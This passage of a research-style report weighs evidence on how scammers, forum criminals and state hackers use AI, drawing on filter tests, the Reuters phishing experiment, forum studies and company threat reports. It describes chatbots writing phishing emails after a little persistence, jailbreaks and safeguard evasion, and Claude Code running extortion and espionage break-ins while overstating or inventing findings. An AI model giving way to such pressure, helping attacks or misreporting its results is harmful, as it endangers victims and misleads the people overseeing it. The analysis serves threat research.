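The study also tested three content filters, from OpenAI, Google and Meta, on 250 invented week-long conversations covering first contact and trust-building. GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, and human experts on these scams reviewed 40 per cent of them. None of the filters correctly identified any of them as scams. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8 per cent, but always for the wrong reason, such as mistaking affectionate teasing for harassment.

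Meta's filter caught 97.6 per cent of invented tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands. The romance conversations stop before anyone asks for money, so they contain little for a filter to catch. A filter strict enough to flag them would probably also flag a lot of ordinary courtship. OpenAI's and Google's filters mainly look for abusive language and missed the tax scams too.

The 0 per cent figure applies to tools that check one message at a time. AI companies can also look at everything an account does and use outside tips. OpenAI began its Poipet investigation after a lead from WhatsApp. In the dating-service network, some users had asked ChatGPT for tax advice and given their occupation as "scammer". An account that writes love letters, forges trading screens and keeps a list of workers' fines is far easier to recognise than any single letter. A gang could hide this pattern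 by spreading the work over many accounts or models.

### The Reuters phishing test

*We set out to craft a phishing scam*, a 2025 report by the news agency Reuters, also paired insiders' accounts with an experiment, on a smaller scale. Reporters asked six chatbots for phishing emails aimed at older people. The chatbots mostly refused openly fraudulent requests but complied after a little persistence. Sometimes they refused a request in one session and granted it minutes later in another. The reporters chose the nine most convincing emails, written by five of the chatbots. Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard, sent a selection to 108 older volunteers in California.

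About 11 per cent of the volunteers clicked on a link. For comparison, Reuters reports that 5.8 per cent of the simulated phishing emails sent by clients of the security company Proofpoint fooled employees. But the 11 per cent is a share of people, most of whom could have received more than one email, and the 5.8 per cent is a share of emails. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports 12 successes from 268 emails, or 4.5 per cent. Per email, the chatbots therefore did slightly worse than Proofpoint's clients, but the comparison means little because retired volunteers and office workers are such different groups.

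The experiment included no emails written by people, so it cannot show whether AI made the deception more effective. In an earlier study that Heiding led, ChatGPT's emails worked about as well on students as emails written by people. That would still help a criminal, who could get the same result with less work. The reporters chose the best emails, which also contributed to the success rate, though a gang would presumably do the same. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about emails and received several within days, which may have made them more careful than usual. People who click also may not lose any money. One man who clicked had given his card details to a real scammer the previous Christmas, but his bank had blocked the payment.

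Heiding and Lermen describe Meta's models as the most successful, with eight clicks from 91 emails, while ChatGPT's 33 emails got none. Reuters says that the study did not measure the chatbots' relative powers of deception, which is the better reading because, if every email had the same 4.5 per cent chance of getting a click, 33 emails would all fail about 22 per cent of the time.

Reuters also interviewed three former forced labourers. One of them, Duncan Okindo from Kenya, spent about four months in a compound on the Myanmar-Thailand border. He says in Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) that he posed as a rich American investor to cheat estate agents. When they asked about cryptocurrency or local house prices, he pasted their questions into ChatGPT and sent back the answers. Reuters could not verify every detail, but a charity involved in his rescue confirmed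 that he was among several Kenyans freed from compounds. His story also broadly matched those of about a dozen other forced labourers.

A Burmese man who entered a compound in 2022 said that ChatGPT's release that year had transformed his job, letting him court dozens of people at once. If he had worked there for some time before the release, he could compare his work before and after it, but he would also have become more experienced, which may explain part of the improvement he noticed.

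### Joining the two kinds of evidence

Unlike study volunteers, the former workers could report which tasks bosses gave to AI, why people still did the rest, and what happened to workers who missed a target. Okindo described beatings and electric shocks. A worker under that threat will not give up just because a chatbot refuses him, and he can ask the person at the next desk for help.

The experimenters could compare partners under similar conditions and observe what volunteers did. No scam worker could have told Gressel's team whether an unaided chatbot would win more trust than a person, because none had seen a chatbot do the whole job. Okindo also could not know how many of his victims would have believed him if he had written every message himself.

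In both projects, however, the experiment tested something different from what the workers described. Reuters' insiders described using ChatGPT to help with long conversations, but its volunteers received single emails. Gressel's insiders worked with a chatbot's help, while the volunteers talked to a chatbot working alone. The interviews and experiments both suggest that chatbots can write persuasive messages, but neither experiment measures the uplift scam workers got from using chatbots to translate and polish their own.

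Researchers could come closer to the conditions of real scams by asking volunteers to win a stranger's trust in a language they do not speak, giving half of them a chatbot and the rest ordinary translation software. To learn whether the extra trust brought in more money, they would need the gangs' financial records from before and after ChatGPT arrived. Such records probably exist, since the gang in the Indonesian dating scam had ChatGPT write daily reports listing each victim and how much the gang hoped to take in the final payment.

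## What do hackers and fraudsters say about AI on their own forums?

Members of hacking forums, unlike workers in scam compounds, are free to try a chatbot, complain about it and go back to their old methods. They discuss this with each other rather than with a researcher, and their dated posts show what they thought at the time. But they also advertise, boast and repeat the news, and some are not criminals. In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) point out that security companies and governments place analysts on the forums, and that these analysts have to post regularly to keep their cover.

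Hughes and colleagues did the fullest academic study of these discussions, using CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of forum posts and chat messages.

### How the researchers chose what to read

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB for 13 terms, including "GPT", "Claude" and "model", and kept the whole thread if any post matched. The search ran to 10 December 2025 and found 808,526 threads. They then dropped threads that began before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, which left 97,895. Many of these have little to do with AI, since a thread about a phone model would match too.

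A program then sorted the threads into 122 topics, and the researchers judged 11 of these topics to be about AI. None of the 11 ever had more than 100 new threads in a month. These counts understate the interest in AI, because the program failed to place 43.7 per cent of the threads from six AI boards in any topic.

Two of the researchers read 3,203 threads closely. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates and another 300 by topic. A small language model picked the remaining 2,603 as related to AI-assisted coding, but about a fifth of those were irrelevant. Other uses of AI were far more common in the first two samples, so the model's picks alone would have exaggerated the forums' interest in AI coding. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

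The researchers did not count how many members reported success or failure, or say how often the two readers agreed, so their conclusions depend on their judgement. But few people have read as many of these threads.

### Two scenarios, and what the forums showed

The study compares the forums with two imagined futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a science-fiction series, one person can buy a "crime-gang-in-a-box", in which AI agents do most of the work that a gang does now. In the more modest scenario, "Vibercrime", experts work somewhat faster and more beginners get started, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same. The name comes from vibe coding, which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it.

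Up to the end of 2025, beginners on the forums gained little from chatbots, less than they would have even in the modest scenario. Members who could already program found chatbots useful for routine tasks. One had tried ten scripts for sorting his email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked first time. Most such stories came from members' day jobs and hobbies. One member said beginners didn't know which part of the code had broken, or even how to ask the chatbot to fix it. When someone posted a way of disguising malicious software with DeepSeek's help, another member replied that if he were a security analyst, he would be celebrating. The researchers found no credible account of a chatbot discovering a new security flaw, and no serious malicious software for sale with a language model built in.

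AI made more difference to spam, social media bots and small-scale fraud. Forum members filled websites with AI-written articles to attract search traffic and advertising money, or sold AI-written e-books. This often earned them a few hundred dollars a week and took a lot of editing by hand. Bot operators used AI to vary their posts, which makes automated accounts harder to spot. One man who sold sexual content under a false identity said he answered messages with a cloned voice and occasionally made a live deepfake video call.

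AI also damaged some of these businesses. Website owners blamed Google's AI summaries for taking their visitors, and some romance scammers thought potential victims were turning to chatbots for company instead.

The forums showed some sign that safeguards worked. Jailbreaks circulated easily at first, but from late 2024 members complained that they were hard to find and usually lasted between a few days and a week. Many switched to open-weight models, on which a jailbreak keeps working, but found them slower and less capable. Dupont and colleagues quote a member of the forum XSS who told others in June 2025 that a home computer would never give them "even 1%" of the power of a commercial model.

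These complaints are good evidence that safeguards slow criminals down, but we can't tell from them how many crimes the safeguards prevented. A programmer who asks only for harmless-looking pieces of code may never need a jailbreak.

Hughes and colleagues also point to the trade in fake nude images of real women, which one group offered in 2023 at $1 each or $75 for 90. They reason that customers would not pay if they could easily make such images with ordinary tools, and suggest tracking the price to measure how well safeguards work. This measure is useful, but competition between sellers and cheaper computing would also lower the price.

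### The market for criminal chatbots

From 2023, sellers advertised chatbots made for crime, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access and much speculation, but almost no one who described doing anything useful with one. When the apparent developers of one well-known product shut it down, they said it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They were complaining about press attention at the time, so they had a reason to understate what it could do, but sceptical forum members had already said the same.

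Dupont and colleagues found a similar market in 163 threads from 21 forums, posted between January and July 2025. Criminal AI products came up in 50 threads. Posters named 27 of these products but mentioned only six more than twice. Lawful products came up in 61 threads, and ChatGPT alone in 32. According to Help Net Security's article on the study, *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, many of the criminal products passed the customer's question to a mainstream model along with a jailbreak. Buyers complained that services soon disappeared and worried that sellers were logging their chats.

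They were right to worry about their data. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that someone broke into WormGPT in 2026 and exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription levels of about 19,000 users. The breach also shows that far more people signed up than the forum discussions suggest, but it doesn't show whether they got anything useful for their money.

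Few sellers offered products based on uncensored models, which are open-weight models without the usual refusals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched three forums for the names of such models and collected 16,106 listings, but only 32 were relevant. Twenty of those promoted applications, and in the other 12, skilled users explained how to build one at home.

By 2026 many sellers were offering access to ordinary models instead. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a trade in API keys, the codes that let software use a paid account. Some sellers steal the keys, so the owner pays for the criminal's requests. Pogorelec cites a reseller that charged $0.053 per million units of input text for a Chinese open-weight model, about a twentieth of the official price of $1.12. At that price, some schemes that were too expensive to automate may become profitable.

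### Why criminals did not adopt AI faster

Hughes and colleagues explain why cybercriminals have been slow to adopt AI by treating them as small start-ups. Most download or buy scripts, website templates and stolen data that others have already tested, rather than making their own tools. A beginner without a chatbot would therefore use a ready-made script rather than write malicious software from scratch, so a chatbot provides uplift only if it is more useful than that script.

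Writing code also seldom holds these businesses back. Their owners have more trouble with administration, finding customers and turning the proceeds into usable money. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) give some support for this. They searched 373,024 posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026 in nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a forum on the Tor anonymity network. AI was mentioned in 1,102 of them, or 0.30 per cent. Of these, 682 were in the hacking community, three in the one about banks and five in the one about money laundering.

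AI appears in about 1 per cent of posts even in the hacking community, so "saturates" is a strong word for Sundriyal and colleagues to use about AI in the communities where members share knowledge. The small numbers of posts about AI in other communities do not prove that launderers avoid it, since someone can use ChatGPT to translate a message to a bank without mentioning it on Dread. A search of Dread could also easily have missed the scam-compound workers who used ChatGPT every day.

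A new method also has to make money quickly, because cybercriminals have no outside investors to fund failed experiments, the police may shut them down, and competitors copy whatever works until it is no longer profitable. The security company ReliaQuest similarly thinks it makes more economic sense for criminals to abuse existing AI tools than to build their own, which is expensive and gives unreliable results.

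Newcomers join forums for company and reputation as well as knowledge, and a chatbot offers only knowledge. One member objected to AI-written replies because "forums are inherently human". Others argued over whether using AI made someone a "skid", their insult for a person who runs tools without understanding them. One experienced programmer warned that relying on AI had quickly eroded his skills.

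This explanation fits the people on the forums, but researchers could not observe the people it doesn't fit. A newcomer who doesn't want company can learn from a chatbot alone and never join. Members may also hide how much they use AI because of the stigma, while sellers have an incentive to exaggerate the role of AI in their products. Sophos describes a seller who added a connection to Claude to an established hacking tool and advertised the result as an update.

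### Are laboratory jailbreaks a poor guide to crime?

Hughes and colleagues call laboratory jailbreaks "a poor guide" to what criminals adopt. Experienced researchers with good equipment can do things that forum members cannot, and a method that works may still cost more than an old script. They compare these jailbreaks to Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts computer memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring parts of it. Researchers have studied Rowhammer closely, but criminals hardly use it.

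The forums support this argument for common crimes. Researchers had been publishing jailbreaks since 2023, yet by the end of 2025 there was still no trade in serious malware written by chatbots. If jailbreaks for hosted models stop working within days, a successful test is also weak evidence of what a criminal can do the following month. That objection is weaker for open-weight models.

But the comparison with Rowhammer is misleading in one way, because Rowhammer takes rare expertise, while anyone can copy and paste a jailbreak prompt. Dupont and colleagues found members sharing academic papers on jailbreaking and discussing how to use them for crime. In July 2025, one member linked to a paper from the previous month. Laboratory methods can therefore reach criminals quickly, whether or not the criminals make money from them.

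The argument is also about what criminals usually do, whereas red-teamers ask what someone could do. Usual behavior matters most for spam, because the damage comes from volume. But one capable and determined user may be enough for an attack that could kill many people, so forum members' lack of interest is not very reassuring there.

Criminals may also later do what was first shown in a laboratory. In 2025 Hughes and colleagues found almost no forum discussion of AI agents running criminal operations. In June 2026 Fadilpašić reported that an unskilled hacker had used coding agents to breach 14 companies, although he left serious flaws in his work (*A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*). *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) dates the first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model to July. Two cases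 do not show that such attacks are common, but they show that forum discussions in 2025 were a poor guide to what was possible a few months later.

### What changed in 2026

The main CrimeBB sample ends just before capable coding agents became widespread, so Hughes and colleagues took a second sample that runs to 10 July 2026 and read 575 threads from it. From January, forum members adopted Claude for coding on a large scale, much as ordinary programmers did. Beginners still complained that they could not produce anything useful. Others announced a finished project and then found that nobody would pay for it. Members used agents mostly for dull administrative work and for running bots. Many reported that prices for programming work were falling.

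The second sample is weaker evidence of how common any of this was, because a language model selected 548 of the 575 threads, and the researchers had already found that the model's choices gave a distorted picture. It is better evidence about beginners, since their success stories should appear in threads about AI coding. The headline of the University of Edinburgh's announcement of the study, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, fits the years up to 2025 much better than 2026, when adoption was widespread.

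Forum members have changed their minds about AI several times. In 2023 many were excited about it, but by 2025 they were more sceptical of its abilities and more worried about their jobs. Sophos found the same mixture in 2026. From January that year, more members offered to hire or work with people who could operate AI for them, which suggests that using it well still took skills many of them lacked. In April, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and combine software flaws about as well as highly skilled researchers. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reports that many forum members thought company executives were overreacting, while others worried about their own future.

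Pogorelec describes a later study by the security company Bitsight, which followed 16 forums from February to August 2026. Talk about jailbreaks grew by roughly three quarters, and mentions of AI agents and related techniques grew by 67 per cent. Mentions of criminal chatbots such as WormGPT fell by 8.7 per cent. Skilled members moved to open-weight models, and some removed the models' refusals themselves. One seller offered an autonomous hacking tool that ran on stolen API keys and claimed it had made 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight could not verify. In June, *Dark AI* (2026), by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, reported threads about AI-powered attacks on at least seven forums but judged full automation unattainable.

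The evidence that beginners gain little from AI is therefore strong for 2023 to 2025 but weaker for 2026. None of these studies includes posts from after August 2026, and the models have improved since then.

### Why the counts disagree

Security companies often report large increases in criminal talk about AI. According to CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026), the company Halcyon counted 38 posts about AI tools in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026. Channel Insider's *AI-Powered Cybercrime Surges 1,500%, Report Finds* (2026) takes the figure in its title from another company, Flashpoint. Flashpoint later found criminal AI toolkits in more than 22 million posts from the first half of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026).

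These figures can all be accurate without contradicting the CrimeBB study. Thirty-eight is a very low starting point, and a few sellers who repeat an advertisement across many channels could produce much of the rise. Some companies also count Telegram messages. The one that supplied Dupont's data collected from 170 forums but more than 87,000 Telegram channels. Advertisement counts also measure what sellers hope to sell rather than how buyers use it.

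Group-IB, another security company, describes criminals' adoption of AI as strikingly fast. But it counted 298,231 replies to posts about AI abuse in 2025, compared with more than 300,000 in 2023, so the amount of discussion had hardly changed. Use may still have grown, because people who know how to use a tool have less reason to ask about it.

Bitsight's figures for other crimes show that post counts prove little. Mentions of ransomware on the forums it tracks fell by 49 per cent in the same months. Pogorelec attributes part of the drop to police takedowns and moves to closed channels, not to a collapse in ransomware.

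### Who does not post

CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join, so it has little on invitation-only groups, organised crime or state hackers. Dupont's team included some forums that vet their members, but people there may also keep their best methods to themselves. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* argues that criminals who run their own models no longer need to buy tools or speak to developers on public forums. The point is sound, though Flashpoint has an interest in making it because it sells information about such hidden activity.

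Hughes and colleagues reply that a really useful method would eventually lead to guides, tools and services for sale on the forums, as earlier methods did. This is a reasonable argument against the idea that AI has transformed ordinary cybercrime unnoticed. It is weaker for a small group that earns more by keeping quiet, or for a method that needs no guide because the AI system explains what to do.

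The researchers also interpret silence in two ways. They take the lack of posts about AI-written malware as a sign that it isn't working, but suggest that talk about AI-written articles declined because members had mastered the technique. The second interpretation has some support, since members had earlier shared strategies and reported successes. Still, a skilled programmer who began using a coding agent in 2026 might have had nothing to ask from the start.

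Chatbots may also be drawing people away from the forums. Members complained about falling traffic and an ageing membership, and some posted chatbot-written explanations to build a reputation. Beginners can now ask a chatbot what they would once have asked on a forum, so fewer of the people who find AI most helpful may leave posts for researchers to study.

Records from attackers' own computers can reveal some of these silent users. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analyses prompts that the security company Cisco Talos collected from machines where attackers ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. Such logs can include attackers who never joined a forum, but only those whose machines the company could observe.

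## What do investigations show about state hackers and organised cybercriminals?

Researchers can rarely interview serving state hackers. The hackers' employers forbid them to discuss their work, and they usually live in countries that will neither arrest them nor let foreign academics question them. Leaders of large criminal groups are almost as hard to reach, and neither they nor state hackers have much reason to post on forums. Most evidence about how both groups use AI therefore comes from investigators who study the traces they leave.

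The main evidence comes from account records, malicious software and the computers that hackers broke into. An American indictment can add names, dates and private messages, but no jury will hear the evidence if the accused never leave Russia or China. Intelligence agencies sometimes publicly blame a foreign government for an attack, usually without revealing the intercepts or informants that convinced them.

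Investigators usually learn the most about AI use from account records, but they sometimes find evidence of it in malicious software too. In November 2025 Google reported the first malicious programs it had found that query a language model while running.

### How companies find and identify hackers

A company has to notice an account before it can investigate it, and outsiders sometimes help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic that the company found after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian mercenaries. Sometimes the company acts before it can learn anything about AI use. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes four accounts that people created in October 2024 from internet addresses that security companies had already linked to North Korean hackers.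 Anthropic's system banned two immediately and the owners abandoned the others, so none of the four sent a request.

Investigators then look for signs that several accounts belong to the same people, such as a shared email address, similar code or bursts of activity at the same hours. The label they give the group, such as Anthropic's GTG-1002, means only that they believe the accounts acted together.

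Linking a group to a government can be hard. In October 2025, OpenAI described a cluster of accounts whose users wrote in Korean and worked at hours consistent with North Korea. The cluster also overlapped with a campaign that another company had tied to spying on South Korean diplomats. OpenAI declined to attribute the accounts to North Korea because it could not independently confirm the link.

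Attribution is more convincing when investigators with different evidence identify the same group. OpenAI also found Chinese-language accounts that overlapped with a group the security company Volexity calls UTA0388. At least one of the ChatGPT accounts was registered with an email address reportedly used to send phishing messages. Volexity, which had studied the attacks from the victims' side, also found strong evidence of AI use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns*. The hackers therefore very likely used AI, but investigators still infer their link to the Chinese government from their language and choice of targets.

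Account records can include what operators tell their bosses, which an interviewer would rarely see. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people running a covert influence operation who had ChatGPT polish their work reports. Those reports revealed how they tried to avoid exposure. The operators may have exaggerated in them, but they weren't trying to impress a researcher.

OpenAI says it could not verify what one Russian-speaking malware developer did outside ChatGPT. Anthropic could follow a similar case slightly further, because samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public scanning service, within two hours of Claude writing the code. The samples suggest that someone had started using the malware, but not that it harmed anyone.

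### Two campaigns in 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software with Claude, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude took part in the break-ins, sorted the stolen files, analysed the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000.

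Anthropic concludes that one person with AI can have the impact of a criminal team. Seventeen victims in a month is a lot for one person, but the company does not say how many the criminal could attack before using Claude. The criminal also gave Claude a set of preferred methods, which suggests some experience. Anthropic reports the sums demanded but no payments, so it is unclear whether the campaign made any money.

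A month later the company detected a more ambitious operation. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts and notifying victims as it went.

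The hackers had built software that ran several copies of Claude at once and kept track of their work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from the search for weaknesses to the break-in. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It bases this on the pattern of activity, which peaked at several operations a second, far too fast for a person.

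In one of the report's two examples of how the work was divided, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. On these figures, people supplied at most 14 per cent of the working time and perhaps as little as 1 per cent. But time is a poor measure of their contribution, since a minute spent choosing a target can matter more than an hour of searching its network. The examples also leave out the work people did to build the software. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part.

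Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported obtaining passwords that turned out not to work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What outside researchers doubted

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the espionage report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as internet addresses, that let other organisations check whether the same hackers have attacked them. He also said that the hackers' methods were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies and research labs. This helps those organisations defend themselves, but everyone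 else still has to rely on Anthropic's account of what happened. Anthropic's September 2026 report publishes indicators for several of its cases.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign. But she pointed out that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, or how often people had to intervene. This is the most important objection, because hackers have used automated tools for decades. If an ordinary scanner could have done half of Claude's work, the 80 to 90 per cent figure would be far too high as a measure of what AI added.

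Klein estimates that without AI the work would have taken a team of about ten. He knows the records better than his critics do, but he is still guessing how the campaign would have gone without AI. Even if he is right, a government that employs many hackers could probably have found ten people. Saving that much labour would matter much more to a small gang.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build something private. She suggested they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. They may also have preferred Claude to the alternatives, or have been contractors who used whatever was convenient. Klein based the attribution partly on overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and on targets that would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also kept office hours,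 took weekends off and apparently stopped work for a Chinese holiday. Office hours are weak evidence, because they fit any salaried employee in that time zone and other hackers could imitate them. The overlaps could be much stronger evidence, but Klein said he could not reveal everything that pointed to China.

Some researchers suspected that Anthropic's account was a marketing exercise, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. A company benefits if people think its model is good enough for a spy agency. But Anthropic also admitted that its safeguards had failed to prevent the break-ins and that Claude had invented results, both of which reflect badly on its product.

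None of these critics disproved that the campaign happened or showed that Claude played only a small part in it. They had better grounds for doubting its wider significance. Anthropic wrote that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out similar attacks, but it also described GTG-1002 as well resourced and professionally coordinated, so the group's success cannot show what beginners would achieve.

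### Faster old methods or new abilities?

OpenAI reached a more modest conclusion at about the same time. Between February 2024 and October 2025, it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of all kinds, and repeatedly found people adding AI to their existing routines. In its cyber cases, OpenAI saw no evidence that its models had provided new tactics or new offensive capabilities. For instance, the Chinese-language group that overlapped with UTA0388 mostly used them to polish phishing emails and fix its own code.

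The hackers OpenAI observed asked for text and code and used them elsewhere, while those Anthropic observed had Claude act inside victims' networks. OpenAI also applied a strict test in some cases, asking whether hackers could have found the same help in public sources. Much of what an expert hacker knows is public but takes years to learn, so a model that supplies it on demand can provide substantial uplift and still fail that test.

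Google's reports show how quickly hackers' use of AI changed after that. In February 2026, Google saw hackers only beginning to show interest in building AI agents. By May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an "industrial-scale application" of AI. According to CyberInsider, its September edition included a criminal who used a team of agents to build and launch a large operation in less than six hours to steal login details. In the 16 November edition, Google said the use of agents had crossed "a significant threshold", as hackers increasingly moved from simple prompts to groups of agents that work autonomously.

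Google can also see attacks that involve other companies' models, because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for clients. Its reports are therefore a useful check on those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, thinks it is now safe to assume that all such attackers use AI and have benefited from it, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. Near-universal use is plausible, since AI has become common in most office work, but it wouldn't show that attackers benefit. Even the six-hour operation is hard to judge unless we know how long the same criminal would have needed without AI.

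Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This section includes three of them, along with the two from 2025.

| Operation | Who Anthropic thinks was responsible | Organisations targeted | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | A criminal, apparently working alone | At least 17 | Stolen records and ransom demands |
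| Espionage, 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 | A handful of break-ins |
| Espionage, mainly against Ukraine and Europe, 2025–26 | Hackers linked to the Russian state | More than 20 | Emails from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 identity records |
| Espionage from Changsha, China, 2025–26 | Chinese speakers, including two students | About 50 | Student and citizen data, and access to a retailer's systems |
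| Political hacking in Europe, 2026 | One French speaker | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 |

The French-speaking hacktivist broke into a third of the targets. That is probably a higher rate than the Chinese state group's, but political parties and think tanks are likely to be easier targets than large technology companies. The number of victims is still remarkable for one person. The hacktivist also used a previously undocumented flaw in common website software and built a search engine for looking up people linked to a political movement by name.

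Anthropic nevertheless writes that "the attacks themselves are familiar". None of the operations relied on an entirely new kind of attack, but they took less human labour. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data for ransom, broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. Criminals have long robbed companies through their suppliers, but handling so many victims used to take more people.

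A familiar kind of attack can still depend on a flaw that nobody else has found. The Changsha group had agents search security products for unknown flaws around the clock. One of these searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, and the group confirmed several flaws in another product in its own laboratory. This would mainly speed up existing work at a state agency with experienced researchers, but it may give a group that includes undergraduates an ability it would not otherwise have had. The two students were hardly beginners, though, since both were studying computing, and one had worked at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

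The report's claim that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" goes further than its evidence. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm is caused with AI than without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The company can measure all three in the records, but it has to estimate what the same people would have done without Claude. It also chose the most notable and novel cases, so they do not show what ordinary hackers achieve.

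How autonomously an AI acts doesn't reliably indicate how harmful an attack is, either. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. People also still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is broader, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic banned. Of these, 69 per cent had used Claude to develop tools or other resources for an attack, but only 6.5 per cent had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Most of the hackers were therefore still using Claude to prepare attacks rather than to carry them out.

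The study also scored each account's risk by adding together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the year to 56.1 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The ratio of these accounts to low-risk ones rose from about 0.50 to 1.28, so detection could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic had become about 2.5 times better at catching the riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones. That is possible, because Anthropic was building new detectors during the year, but the accounts' growing use of Claude inside networks suggests that users' behaviour changed too. The score does not measure how much harm resulted, because an account can score highly on potential impact alone.

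Company records can also reveal AI misuse that is not apparent from forum posts. Hughes and colleagues found only modest gains among forum users, and no trade in serious malware written by chatbots. Anthropic, however, found a British seller who had offered ransomware on three criminal forums since at least January 2025, for $400 to $1,200, and who seemed unable to build it without Claude. Readers of the advertisement would have had no reason to suspect this. The case shows that AI-written ransomware was for sale, but Anthropic does not report how many copies the seller sold, so we cannot tell from it whether the ransomware mattered to the market.

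### North Korea's remote IT workers

North Korea earns money by placing IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Anthropic reported in 2025 that many of these workers used Claude to invent work histories, prepare for interviews and do the work once hired. About 61 per cent of their activity was work on the visible parts of websites and apps, 26 per cent was other programming and scripts, and 10 per cent was interview preparation. Roughly 80 per cent of their use was consistent with already having a job.

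Anthropic claims that these workers seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally without AI. North Korea used to train such people for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send. Anthropic believes that AI has removed this limit. OpenAI had also listed deceptive employment schemes among the ten cases in its June 2025 report, which supports the claim that people used AI for this type of fraud.

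American court cases offer an independent check, because prosecutors can seize laptops and obtain payroll records and testimony from employers. Christina Chapman of Arizona pleaded guilty to helping North Korean workers pose as Americans. She kept their company laptops at her home so they appeared to be working in the United States. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. According to the Justice Department, the scheme ran from 2020 to 2023, involved more than 300 American companies, some in the Fortune 500, and brought in over $17 million.

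The case confirms that such workers got jobs at large companies, a claim for which Anthropic relied on public reports. It also shows that the fraud did not depend on AI, since the scheme started about two years before ChatGPT came out and ended before Claude Code existed. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of AI as the scheme's "primary enabler", at least for the years before 2024. AI may still have changed who can do the work. The earlier workers may have been highly trained, and those who depend on Claude may have come later.

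Anthropic's evidence that North Korean IT workers depend on Claude is weaker than it looks, because chat records show what the workers asked for but not what they could have done alone. A competent programmer with three secret jobs might hand nearly everything to Claude to save time, and his records would look much like those of someone who cannot program. Some requests do suggest real ignorance. In one of the simulated examples Anthropic published, a worker asks what a colleague's cheerful message about a picnic means, though an excellent programmer from Pyongyang might ask that too.

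Investigators could test the claim that AI has removed the need for training by examining laptops seized from helpers like Chapman. The laptops may contain the code each worker submitted, which investigators could compare with Claude's answers and with the work of people placed before 2022. If the claim is true, court files from the coming years should also show more workers with little technical education. So far, the court evidence for the fraud is much stronger than the evidence for what AI added to it.

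### What the companies cannot see or do not publish

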